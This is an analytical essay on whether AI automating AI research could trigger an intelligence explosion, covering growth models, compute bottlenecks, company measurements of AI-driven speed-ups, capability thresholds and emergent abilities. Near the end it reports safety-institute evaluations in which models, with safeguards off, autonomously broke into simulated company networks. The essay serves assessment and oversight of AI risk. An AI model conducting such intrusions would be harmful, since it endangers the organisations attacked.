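The growth law already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Some researchers think this limit would not constrain progress until late. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from estimates of the returns ratio in three subfields of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that after full automation, if nothing else slowed it, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before.

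The estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the range of plausible values extends well below 1. The calculation also uses an average λ of 1.4, although λ is normally at most 1. With the same returns ratio, the tenfold speed-up would take just under two years if λ were 1 and more than three and a half if λ were 0.5, so a returns ratio above 1 doesn't imply any particular speed.

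A ratio below 1 does not rule out a period of very rapid progress either, as Davidson pointed out in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, which gives a ratio of 0.8, and that automation suddenly makes progress ten times as fast. If software efficiency had been doubling every six months, the next doubling would take 18 days. Each later doubling would take 11% longer than the last, but the first 15 would take only about 21 months in total. Software would then be about 33,000 times as efficient, compared with about 11 times at the old pace.

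These calculations assume that research can make use of any number of AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that a company could find useful work for so many. He notes that no number of extra engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers need to avoid duplicating each other's work.

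Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual models, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. If it improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

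Hardly anyone has studied which of these is realistic. Trammell expects AIs doing research to be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since AIs can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model currently tend to make the same mistakes, so a large team of them may explore fewer ideas than expected for its size.

### Experiments that need computing power

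In his talk, Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to very fast software progress, though not a decisive one. The objection matters because AI systems could multiply research labour much faster than companies could build chips.

How much a shortage of chips would slow research depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computing power to labour when the relative cost of labour rises by 1%. A haulage company needs one driver per lorry whatever drivers cost, so the elasticity between drivers and lorries is 0. If the elasticity is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output.

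Whitfill and Wu's conflicting answers are estimates of this elasticity, based on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that if researchers became 10% more expensive relative to computing power, companies would use about 28% more computing power per researcher. By that estimate, a huge AI workforce could largely work around a shortage of chips.

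Their other model measures computing power by how many experiments it can support near the size of the largest current models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. By that estimate, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

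The data are not good enough to determine which model is better. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, with a third as much going to research as to training, and they applied it to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Whitfill and Wu also describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but their basic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

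An elasticity below 1 limits what extra labour can achieve with a fixed stock of chips, but the limit may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that an elasticity of about 0.83 would let an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and chips have equal weight in the same formula, the maximum falls to 4 times at an elasticity of 0.67 and to twice at 0.5. Fairly small differences in the elasticity can therefore change the result from a modest speed-up to an enormous one, and existing estimates are far too imprecise to tell us which to expect.

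Davidson replies that abundant labour would make each experiment more useful. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment started, stop it as soon as they had their answer, and spend far longer studying the results. They could also concentrate on work that needs few large experiments, such as prompting and scaffolds. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might get better at using small experiments to predict what will work in large models.

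Small experiments are less helpful if the best ideas work only at large scale, as many seem to. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a handful of such ideas might account for much of the measured improvement in efficiency. If so, software progress would slow when training runs stopped growing, however many researchers were looking for new algorithms. But perhaps researchers found such ideas because they expected computing power to keep growing, and would otherwise have looked for different ones.

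### Training time and data

Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, the generation time could not be shorter than the training time. But a company can use better software to shorten training instead of making the model as capable as possible. In Davidson's example, AI researchers have made training 10,000 times as efficient. Training for one month instead of three uses a third of the computing power, so the one-month run is still equivalent to about 3,300 three-month runs with the old methods, and it finishes two months sooner.

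Shortening training works only when progress is already very fast. If better software had only doubled efficiency since the last model, a company that cut training from three months to one would get a worse model than its last one. Training time could therefore slow the early part of an acceleration more than the later part. Companies can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Davidson notes that fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, often uses less than 1% of the original computing power. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much progress such shortcuts could allow.

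A shortage of training data could slow some kinds of progress more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a test, and much of AI research also allows quick tests. Biology allows fewer, because it often requires slow experiments on living things.

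### Chips and electricity

Larger stocks of computing power also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated that renting some chips takes almost no time, while buying tens of thousands takes about six months. Building a data centre takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a factory for the most advanced chips four to five. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year to the wait. When OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, Epoch AI calculated that these longer waits would delay the company from reaching $1 trillion worth until about 2035, instead of about 2030.

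Determined companies can build faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI accepts that early permits, government support or automated construction could shorten the wait. So far, the expected slowdown is hard to see in the overall figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. They also report that growing local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

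Burtsev treats hardware separately from R, as a limit on which capabilities a company can use. In his illustration, ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. In one version, the computing power available when AGI arrives is twice what AGI needs, so the supply must grow another 50-fold to meet ASI's needs. This takes almost 16 years at the growth rate he assumes, about 28% a year, or a little over three years if the supply grows 3.3-fold a year.

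Even the faster figure would greatly change his "rapid transition", in which software improvements alone would lead from AGI to ASI in about five months. But the factor of 100 is an assumption, and AI researchers would be trying to reduce it. If they reduced it to 2, the company would already have all the chips it needed.

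## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

AI does much of the day-to-day work at the leading AI companies, and by late 2026 there is fairly good evidence that it has sped up progress at one of them. Nobody has shown whether R is above 1. Most published figures cover a single part of the feedback, and most come from companies reporting on themselves. The figures can also be interpreted in very different ways. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

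### Code and productivity at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. By then, Claude, the company's family of AI models, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster once Claude could work alone for long periods.

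Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. Long programs are not better than short ones, and when code takes less effort to write, people write things they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they don't amount to four years of progress. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

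A more relevant measure comes from a March 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, the same multiple that Cunningham and colleagues used in their rough calculation of R. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

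Even if the staff were right, research as a whole would not be four times as fast, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole (Amdahl's law). If half the time on a project went to writing code and half to waiting for experiments, writing the code eight times as fast would make the project only 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. In Burtsev's model, this backlog lowers χ, the share of AI's potential contribution that survives development. Burtsev points out that χ may depend on the volume of work as well as on how good the AI is, since reviewers and experiments may not be able to keep up as AI output grows.

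Companies can also automate code review. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website.

### Experiments and research judgement

Code is only part of research, and Anthropic has tested models on some of the other parts. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

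Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as achievable in real training runs, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. The comparison between models is more informative, and is good evidence that AI improved very quickly at one kind of research, where someone else sets the goal and a computer can score the result.

In a more open-ended trial, a group of Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every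 experiment.

The method then failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This matters more for the feedback than the 97%, because a discovery that works only in a small test setting contributes nothing to the next model. One case is not enough to estimate χ, but it shows how a large gain in research ability can fail to improve later models.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated the answer from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview 64%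 of the time.

This result doesn't show that the models have better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Someone who always followed the model would have avoided some bad decisions but also discarded many good ones. The rise from 51% to 64% is still meaningful, because the models were tested on the same moments.

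### Whether overall progress has sped up

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, capabilities should eventually improve faster too. METR tracks capabilities by the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. According to Anthropic, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

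The timing of the growth in task length does not fit an explanation based mainly on AI doing the research. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. Task length doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Growth was faster in the year when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code than in the year when it came to write most of it. Three models from one company don't represent the whole trend well, but they show that something other than automated research can produce rapid growth.

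METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Task length is therefore a poor guide to what happened in the second half of 2026, the period in dispute.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He says this is starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's figures for code and productivity stop in the spring, so they cannot confirm his account.

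METR has since made the most direct outside assessment, in a report on Anthropic dated November 5, 2026, whose conclusions Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the increase. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes the index as the scores of different models on a basket of more than 40 benchmarks.

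This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is making a visible difference. It supports Amodei on the direction and the main cause. It is less clear whether it supports him on the date, because an average since October 2025 looks the same whether the pace doubled at once or rose sharply in the summer.

"Most of the increase" also does not mean most of the progress. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, then the additional AI work supplies 0.5 to 1 of the 2, or 25% to 50% of current progress. AI's total share is higher, because it must already have contributed something before October 2025. But METR's estimate does not imply that AI development has passed the cutover point, after which AI contributes more than people do.

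Mowshowitz draws a more alarming conclusion. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with AI doing all the work, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. Bottlenecks deserve more weight than they get in the extrapolation, because Anthropic has already reported one, in code review, and others might become important only when AI does much more of the work.

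The new data count more heavily against people who had ruled out any such feedback. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* at the end of November that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI, that human researchers had originated every major advance in how AI systems work, and that progress since 2012 showed no inflection point. He was criticizing *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, among others. A year later, Mowshowitz puts the speed-up METR found several months ahead of that scenario's timeline.

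El Louadi's main graph could not have revealed an inflection caused by AI's contribution to research. Its line of "observed" progress is calculated from the growth of training compute, using the known relationship between computing power and a model's errors. If AI had doubled every researcher's productivity in 2025, the line would have looked the same. His other graph compares rising spending with shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points.

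His data also ended in the third quarter of 2025, just before the period in which METR found faster progress. His argument about autonomy was stronger. In Anthropic's own trials, people still chose the problems and decided what counted as success, and the company said in June that AI could not yet design and develop its successor by itself. This is a good objection to claims that AI has taken over its own development, but a weaker one to claims of feedback, which can operate while people still make the important decisions.

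### Google DeepMind's different account

Google DeepMind looked for the same acceleration in its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI is automating some components of the research but people remain involved. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind also lists both of its critical levels for AI research, one for automation and one for acceleration, as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31% that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its alert thresholds for AI research before the end of 2027.

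Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model of that name 53 points on an index of general ability, 23 more than the company's previous model above its cheaper Flash range, released over seven months earlier. Much of this large jump was catching up, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had already made about half the gain and Argon only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a graph of Google's larger models alone, the jump could easily be mistaken for the start of an intelligence explosion.

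Then, on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree with the company's report. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, and links it to the company's faster launches.

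The interview does not necessarily contradict the October report. Suppose each improvement takes 50% more work than it did a year ago, and AI has made researchers 50% more productive. Progress continues at the old pace, so a company that checks for acceleration finds none. Without AI, the pace would have dropped by a third, so the head of the company could fairly call AI a major factor. More frequent launches are weak evidence either way, since a company can split the same amount of progress into more releases.

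The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may also be real, since one company could have better tools for its researchers or could be using AI for parts of the work that matter more to progress. The two assessments cover different periods and use different measures. Incentives could distort both. A company that reports reaching a critical level may have to add safeguards, which gives it a reason to define that level so that it is harder to reach. Amodei wants governments to help slow AI progress, and his case is stronger if the acceleration is dramatic. METR's involvement makes Anthropic's side of the dispute more credible, but a comparable outside assessment of Google DeepMind would do more to explain the difference than further statements from either company.

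### Measurements that could settle the question

Even if everyone agreed that AI progress had doubled in speed, mainly because of AI, R could still be below 1, because companies keep adding chips and researchers. For example, at one company these additions might by themselves raise the pace of progress by 5% a month, while growing difficulty lowers it by 5% a month and feedback from better AI raises it by 3%. The pace would then grow by about 3% a month and double in roughly two years. R would be only 0.6, because the feedback makes up for three fifths of the growing difficulty. If the company stopped adding chips and people, its progress would slow.

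Benchmark graphs are even less helpful near the threshold. With the research pace and half-year delay from the earlier example of Burtsev's equation, a small extra gain doubles about every 20 years if R is 1.05 and halves in about the same time if R is 0.95. Nobody could use a few years of test scores to tell these two cases apart.

On this evidence, R at the leading companies is probably higher than the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, but it could be above or below 1. A careful experiment could narrow the range considerably.

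The most useful measurement would be of how much a better model increases research output. A company could give a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, while the others kept the previous one for two months. Researchers who did not know which teams had which model would then judge the results. Anthropic's survey compared Mythos Preview with no AI, but R depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds to research. If AI has already made people four times as productive but a better version would barely help them further, the survey result would be high even though the feedback is weak. The drawback of the experiment is that half the teams would have to work with a worse model while the company races its competitors.

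To find out how much of that output reaches the next model, the company would have to follow individual ideas through development. It could record which changes came from AI, then train small models with and without them. The share of code that AI wrote is no substitute for these tests, because a single change to the training method might matter more than a hundred thousand lines of code for an internal website.

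Generation time should be easier to measure, but release dates are a poor guide to it because an improved model can help with research as soon as employees start using it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview before its release. An average generation time could also hide faster routes to improvement, such as better scaffolds.

The growth in research difficulty is the hardest part to isolate, because AI tools improve at the same time. The rising research budgets El Louadi describes are some evidence of it, but they also reflect bigger ambitions and competition for scarce chips. To measure it, a company would need to keep some teams on an old model for a year or more and track how much more work each new improvement took. It would also have to measure progress as Burtsev does, by how much the cost of a fixed set of research tasks falls.

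Companies hold nearly all the records this work requires. METR's assessment of Anthropic went further than any other outsider's, although Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted part of the report. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their main job would be to check the company's safety practices, but they could also track how improvements carry over from one model to the next.

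## How steady improvement can produce sudden new abilities

AI systems could gain new abilities suddenly even if they contributed nothing to AI research. People usually want to know whether a system can finish a job, beat an opponent or manage without help. The answer can change from no to yes within months while the system's underlying skill improves at a steady pace. These thresholds don't depend on feedback, so an R below 1 doesn't rule them out.

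### Long tasks and small errors

An AI agent, meaning a system that works through a task by taking one action after another, might get each step right with probability p. If a single mistake ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of task, H, that the agent completes with probability s:

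H = ln(s)/ln(p)

With s at 50%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete tasks of up to 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete tasks of up to 693. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point, and someone who saw only those scores could easily conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

For any particular task, though, the change takes a while. An agent with 95% accuracy per step finishes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. That rises to 37% at 99% accuracy and 90% at 99.9%. If H doubles every four months, the recent pace that Anthropic reports, success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% in about 18 months. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it takes about 31 months.

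The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy does change. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. One reason was that the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell.

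Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. When asked to do all the steps in one go, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. A change in method can therefore increase the length of tasks models can complete much faster than the usual trend. An agent that learned to check its own work could improve in a similar way, since fixing nine out of ten mistakes is as good as making a tenth as many.

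How close an agent is to being useful also depends on how reliable it has to be. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would then complete 14-minute tasks 99% of the time. He withdrew the suggestion in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton indicated that the failure rate falls as a task continues. With a typical value from Hamilton's analysis, the same agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 50 seconds. Another curve fits the data about equally well but gives a 99% task length 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and these estimates differ too much for anyone to say confidently how far AI is from being able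 to do it.

These curves also average over many tasks, some much harder than others of the same length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve cannot show whether the failure rate rises or falls within a single task. Repeated attempts are more informative. Zhao cites a finding that when METR ran a model several times on the same task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, when about 60% would be expected if attempts were independent. A model often either reliably succeeds at a task or reliably fails, so the change from never to always succeeding at a single task may be sharper than it looks on the average curve.

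### Contests against people

In a contest, what counts is the difference in skill between the two sides. Chess players measure this with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Being 382 points behind gives an expected score of 10%, and being 382 points ahead gives 90%, so moving from one to the other takes about 763 points.

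According to a popular account of computer chess, programs improved by 50 rating points a year for 40 years, and a grandmaster who would have won 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because at 50 points a year that reversal would take about 15 years. In ten years, the grandmaster's win rate would fall from about 81% to 19%, which is still a fast change.

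Machines took decades to overtake human chess players as a whole. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, machines matched some human players by 1957 at the latest, but the top machine rating didn't pass the top human rating until 2006. AI Impacts makes a similar argument against the idea that AI progress will jump when machines start to compete with people. It argues that this won't happen at a single moment, because people vary widely in skill and machines do some tasks much better than others.

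That is a good reason to expect gradual effects on something like employment, but some contests have sharper thresholds than a game of chess. Suppose two players play 101 games without draws, and only the overall result matters. A player then needs to gain only about 88 points to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning the match, which takes less than two years at 50 points a year. Conflicts in which small advantages add up over many encounters might be more like the match than the single game. But the calculation assumes that the opponent doesn't improve. If people use AI to defend themselves against AI, the gap between the two sides might hardly change.

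Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes how chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a straight line for decades while computer speed and algorithms improved exponentially. Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo should count as exponential improvement in quality. Their objection is reasonable because every 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

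### The last missing ability

Suppose a task needs five abilities, and an AI system succeeds 95% of the time at each of four of them but only 2% of the time at the fifth. It completes the task 1.6% of the time. If a new training method then raises the fifth ability to 95%, the system completes the task 77% of the time. Tests of the other four abilities would have shown nothing unusual.

The jump is larger when the missing ability arrives late, because the others have had more time to improve. If the other four had been at 60% when the fifth arrived, the system would have completed the task only 12% of the time. So restricting one dangerous ability could delay a dangerous combination but also make it arrive more abruptly.

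AI Impacts has two replies to such arguments. The first is that developers will work hard on whatever is holding back a valuable task. If guns were a hundred times as useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach it. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would not jump. That may be right about economic value, but the guns would still be much more dangerous to the people they are aimed at.

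The other reply is that people can supply the missing ability, as drivers did when they used computers for navigation long before computers could drive. Their help makes the economic benefits of AI more gradual, but it doesn't prevent a jump in what AI can do without people. That jump matters more for whether people could lose control of AI.

### Human and ape brains

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI will probably cross a critical threshold, partly because human ancestors seem to have crossed one. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that human and chimpanzee brains have largely the same parts. Human brains are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but they have no extra engineering module that would explain why only humans have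 been to the moon. Our ancestors' brains also grew gradually, so a series of small changes produced an enormous difference in what the species could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows which changes were decisive, and that nobody can therefore tell how close AI is to a similar threshold. Reaching it might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research. They suggest that AI may lack one last piece, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and that progress could be very fast once a company finds it.

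AI Impacts objects that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for skill at science or engineering. By the standard of short-term success, the gap between humans and earlier hominids may not be unusually large. AI developers do aim for skill at science and engineering, so they would probably build mediocre AI scientists before brilliant ones.

AI Impacts also doubts that the human advantage comes mainly from individual intelligence. Language lets people share discoveries and build on them. People with modern brains lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed, which suggests that a large brain alone was not enough. If the important threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge, AI may have passed part of it already, because developers train it on what people have written. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not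 be thresholds for AI.

The growth of AI models is another reason to doubt the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 was about a thousand times as large as GPT-2, which came out four years earlier. That is roughly five quadruplings. The models improved a great deal, but no single quadrupling obviously produced anything like the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

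The human case is decent evidence that gradual changes to a brain can eventually have huge effects, but weak evidence about when or how abruptly this would happen in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI that surpassed people slowly would be just as deadly, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the human case. They see possible thresholds mainly as a reason to act early.

### The argument over "emergent" abilities

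Researchers have argued at length about sudden abilities in language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they listed dozens of examples. Small versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was much better at it. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, models trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

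Companies may need years to increase training enough to produce a jump on a graph of this kind, so the jump is not necessarily sudden in time. It can still surprise experts. When GPT-3 failed a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's later PaLM model passed with much more training and no major change in design.

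Wei and colleagues also noted that some tests might exaggerate the jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that gets half the digits right scores the same as one that gets none. On six of the tasks, they found that a more gradual measure of error was already improving in small models that scored close to chance.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that this explained many of the reported jumps. If an answer has five digits, raising a model's accuracy on each digit from 50% to 90% raises its chance of getting the whole answer right from 3% to 59%. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer made emergence appear in an image model too by applying similarly strict scoring. The three researchers concluded that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models" (quoted in the review *Emergence*,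 2025).

Later work found that some jumps remain even when performance is measured on a gradual scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Like accuracy, this probability started to rise only after the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, though an abrupt change in a small model's vocabulary is very different from a dangerous new ability.

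*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes an argument similar to the missing-piece explanation, that larger models simply get predictably better at using examples in their instructions. Many tests depend on that one ability, so scores on all of them could rise together.

Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter in practice, because real tasks are often all-or-nothing too. If one digit of the account number in a bank transfer is wrong, none of the money reaches the right person. The five-digit example is the reliability formula with n equal to 5. Schaeffer and his colleagues had a good answer to people who thought something mysterious happened inside large models, but their result does not show that the consequences of AI progress will be gradual.

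Stanford HAI's article also concluded that artificial general intelligence would be foreseeable, which seems too optimistic. Wei and colleagues had a gradual measure that improved before the test scores did, but they still could not use it to predict the model size at which an ability would appear. To predict a threshold, researchers need to know both how fast a model is improving and how good it has to be to do the task.

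### Coding agents in 2025

At the start of 2025, programmers used AI agents mainly for small jobs. By the end of the year, many were giving them large ones. Greater reliability can explain much of this change. By Anthropic's figures, the length of task that its models completed half the time rose from an hour and a half in March 2025 to 12 hours a year later. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, success on a four-hour job would have risen from 16% to 79%. A typical value from Hamilton's analysis gives a smaller rise, from 29% to 70%.

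Now suppose it takes an hour to explain the job and check the result, and the programmer has to do all four hours of work if the agent fails. Using the agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. On average, the programmer loses 22 minutes at a 16% success rate and saves more than two hours at 79%. With the smaller rise, the average saving grows from nine minutes to nearly two hours. In either case, a sensible programmer who had hardly used agents would start using them for most jobs of this size.

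Gaining a missing ability probably contributed as well. Output per engineer at Anthropic began to climb when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, which let it check whether its work was correct.

Even so, Claude took more than a year to go from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's new code to writing over 80%. The size of the leap also depended on how reliable users needed the model to be. Ord notes that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did very well when measured by the length of task it could complete half the time, but was only average when the required success rate was 80%.

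### The network tests of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can break into simulated company networks without human help. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, so by that measure it had greatly improved an existing ability rather than gained a new one.

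AISI also found that results were still improving at the largest computing budget it tried. A model might therefore pass a threshold months after its release, simply because somebody spends more money running it.

That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to last "a lot longer".

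AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what ordinary users could do. Eleven successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%. All the runs were also on the same network. METR's repeated attempts suggest that a model tends either to solve a task every time or never to solve it. If so, 11 successes on one network are much weaker evidence than successes on 11 different networks.

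Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, has results for two of the same models on a wider range of tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest network | never | every completed run |
| Irregular, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, hard | 17% | 39% |
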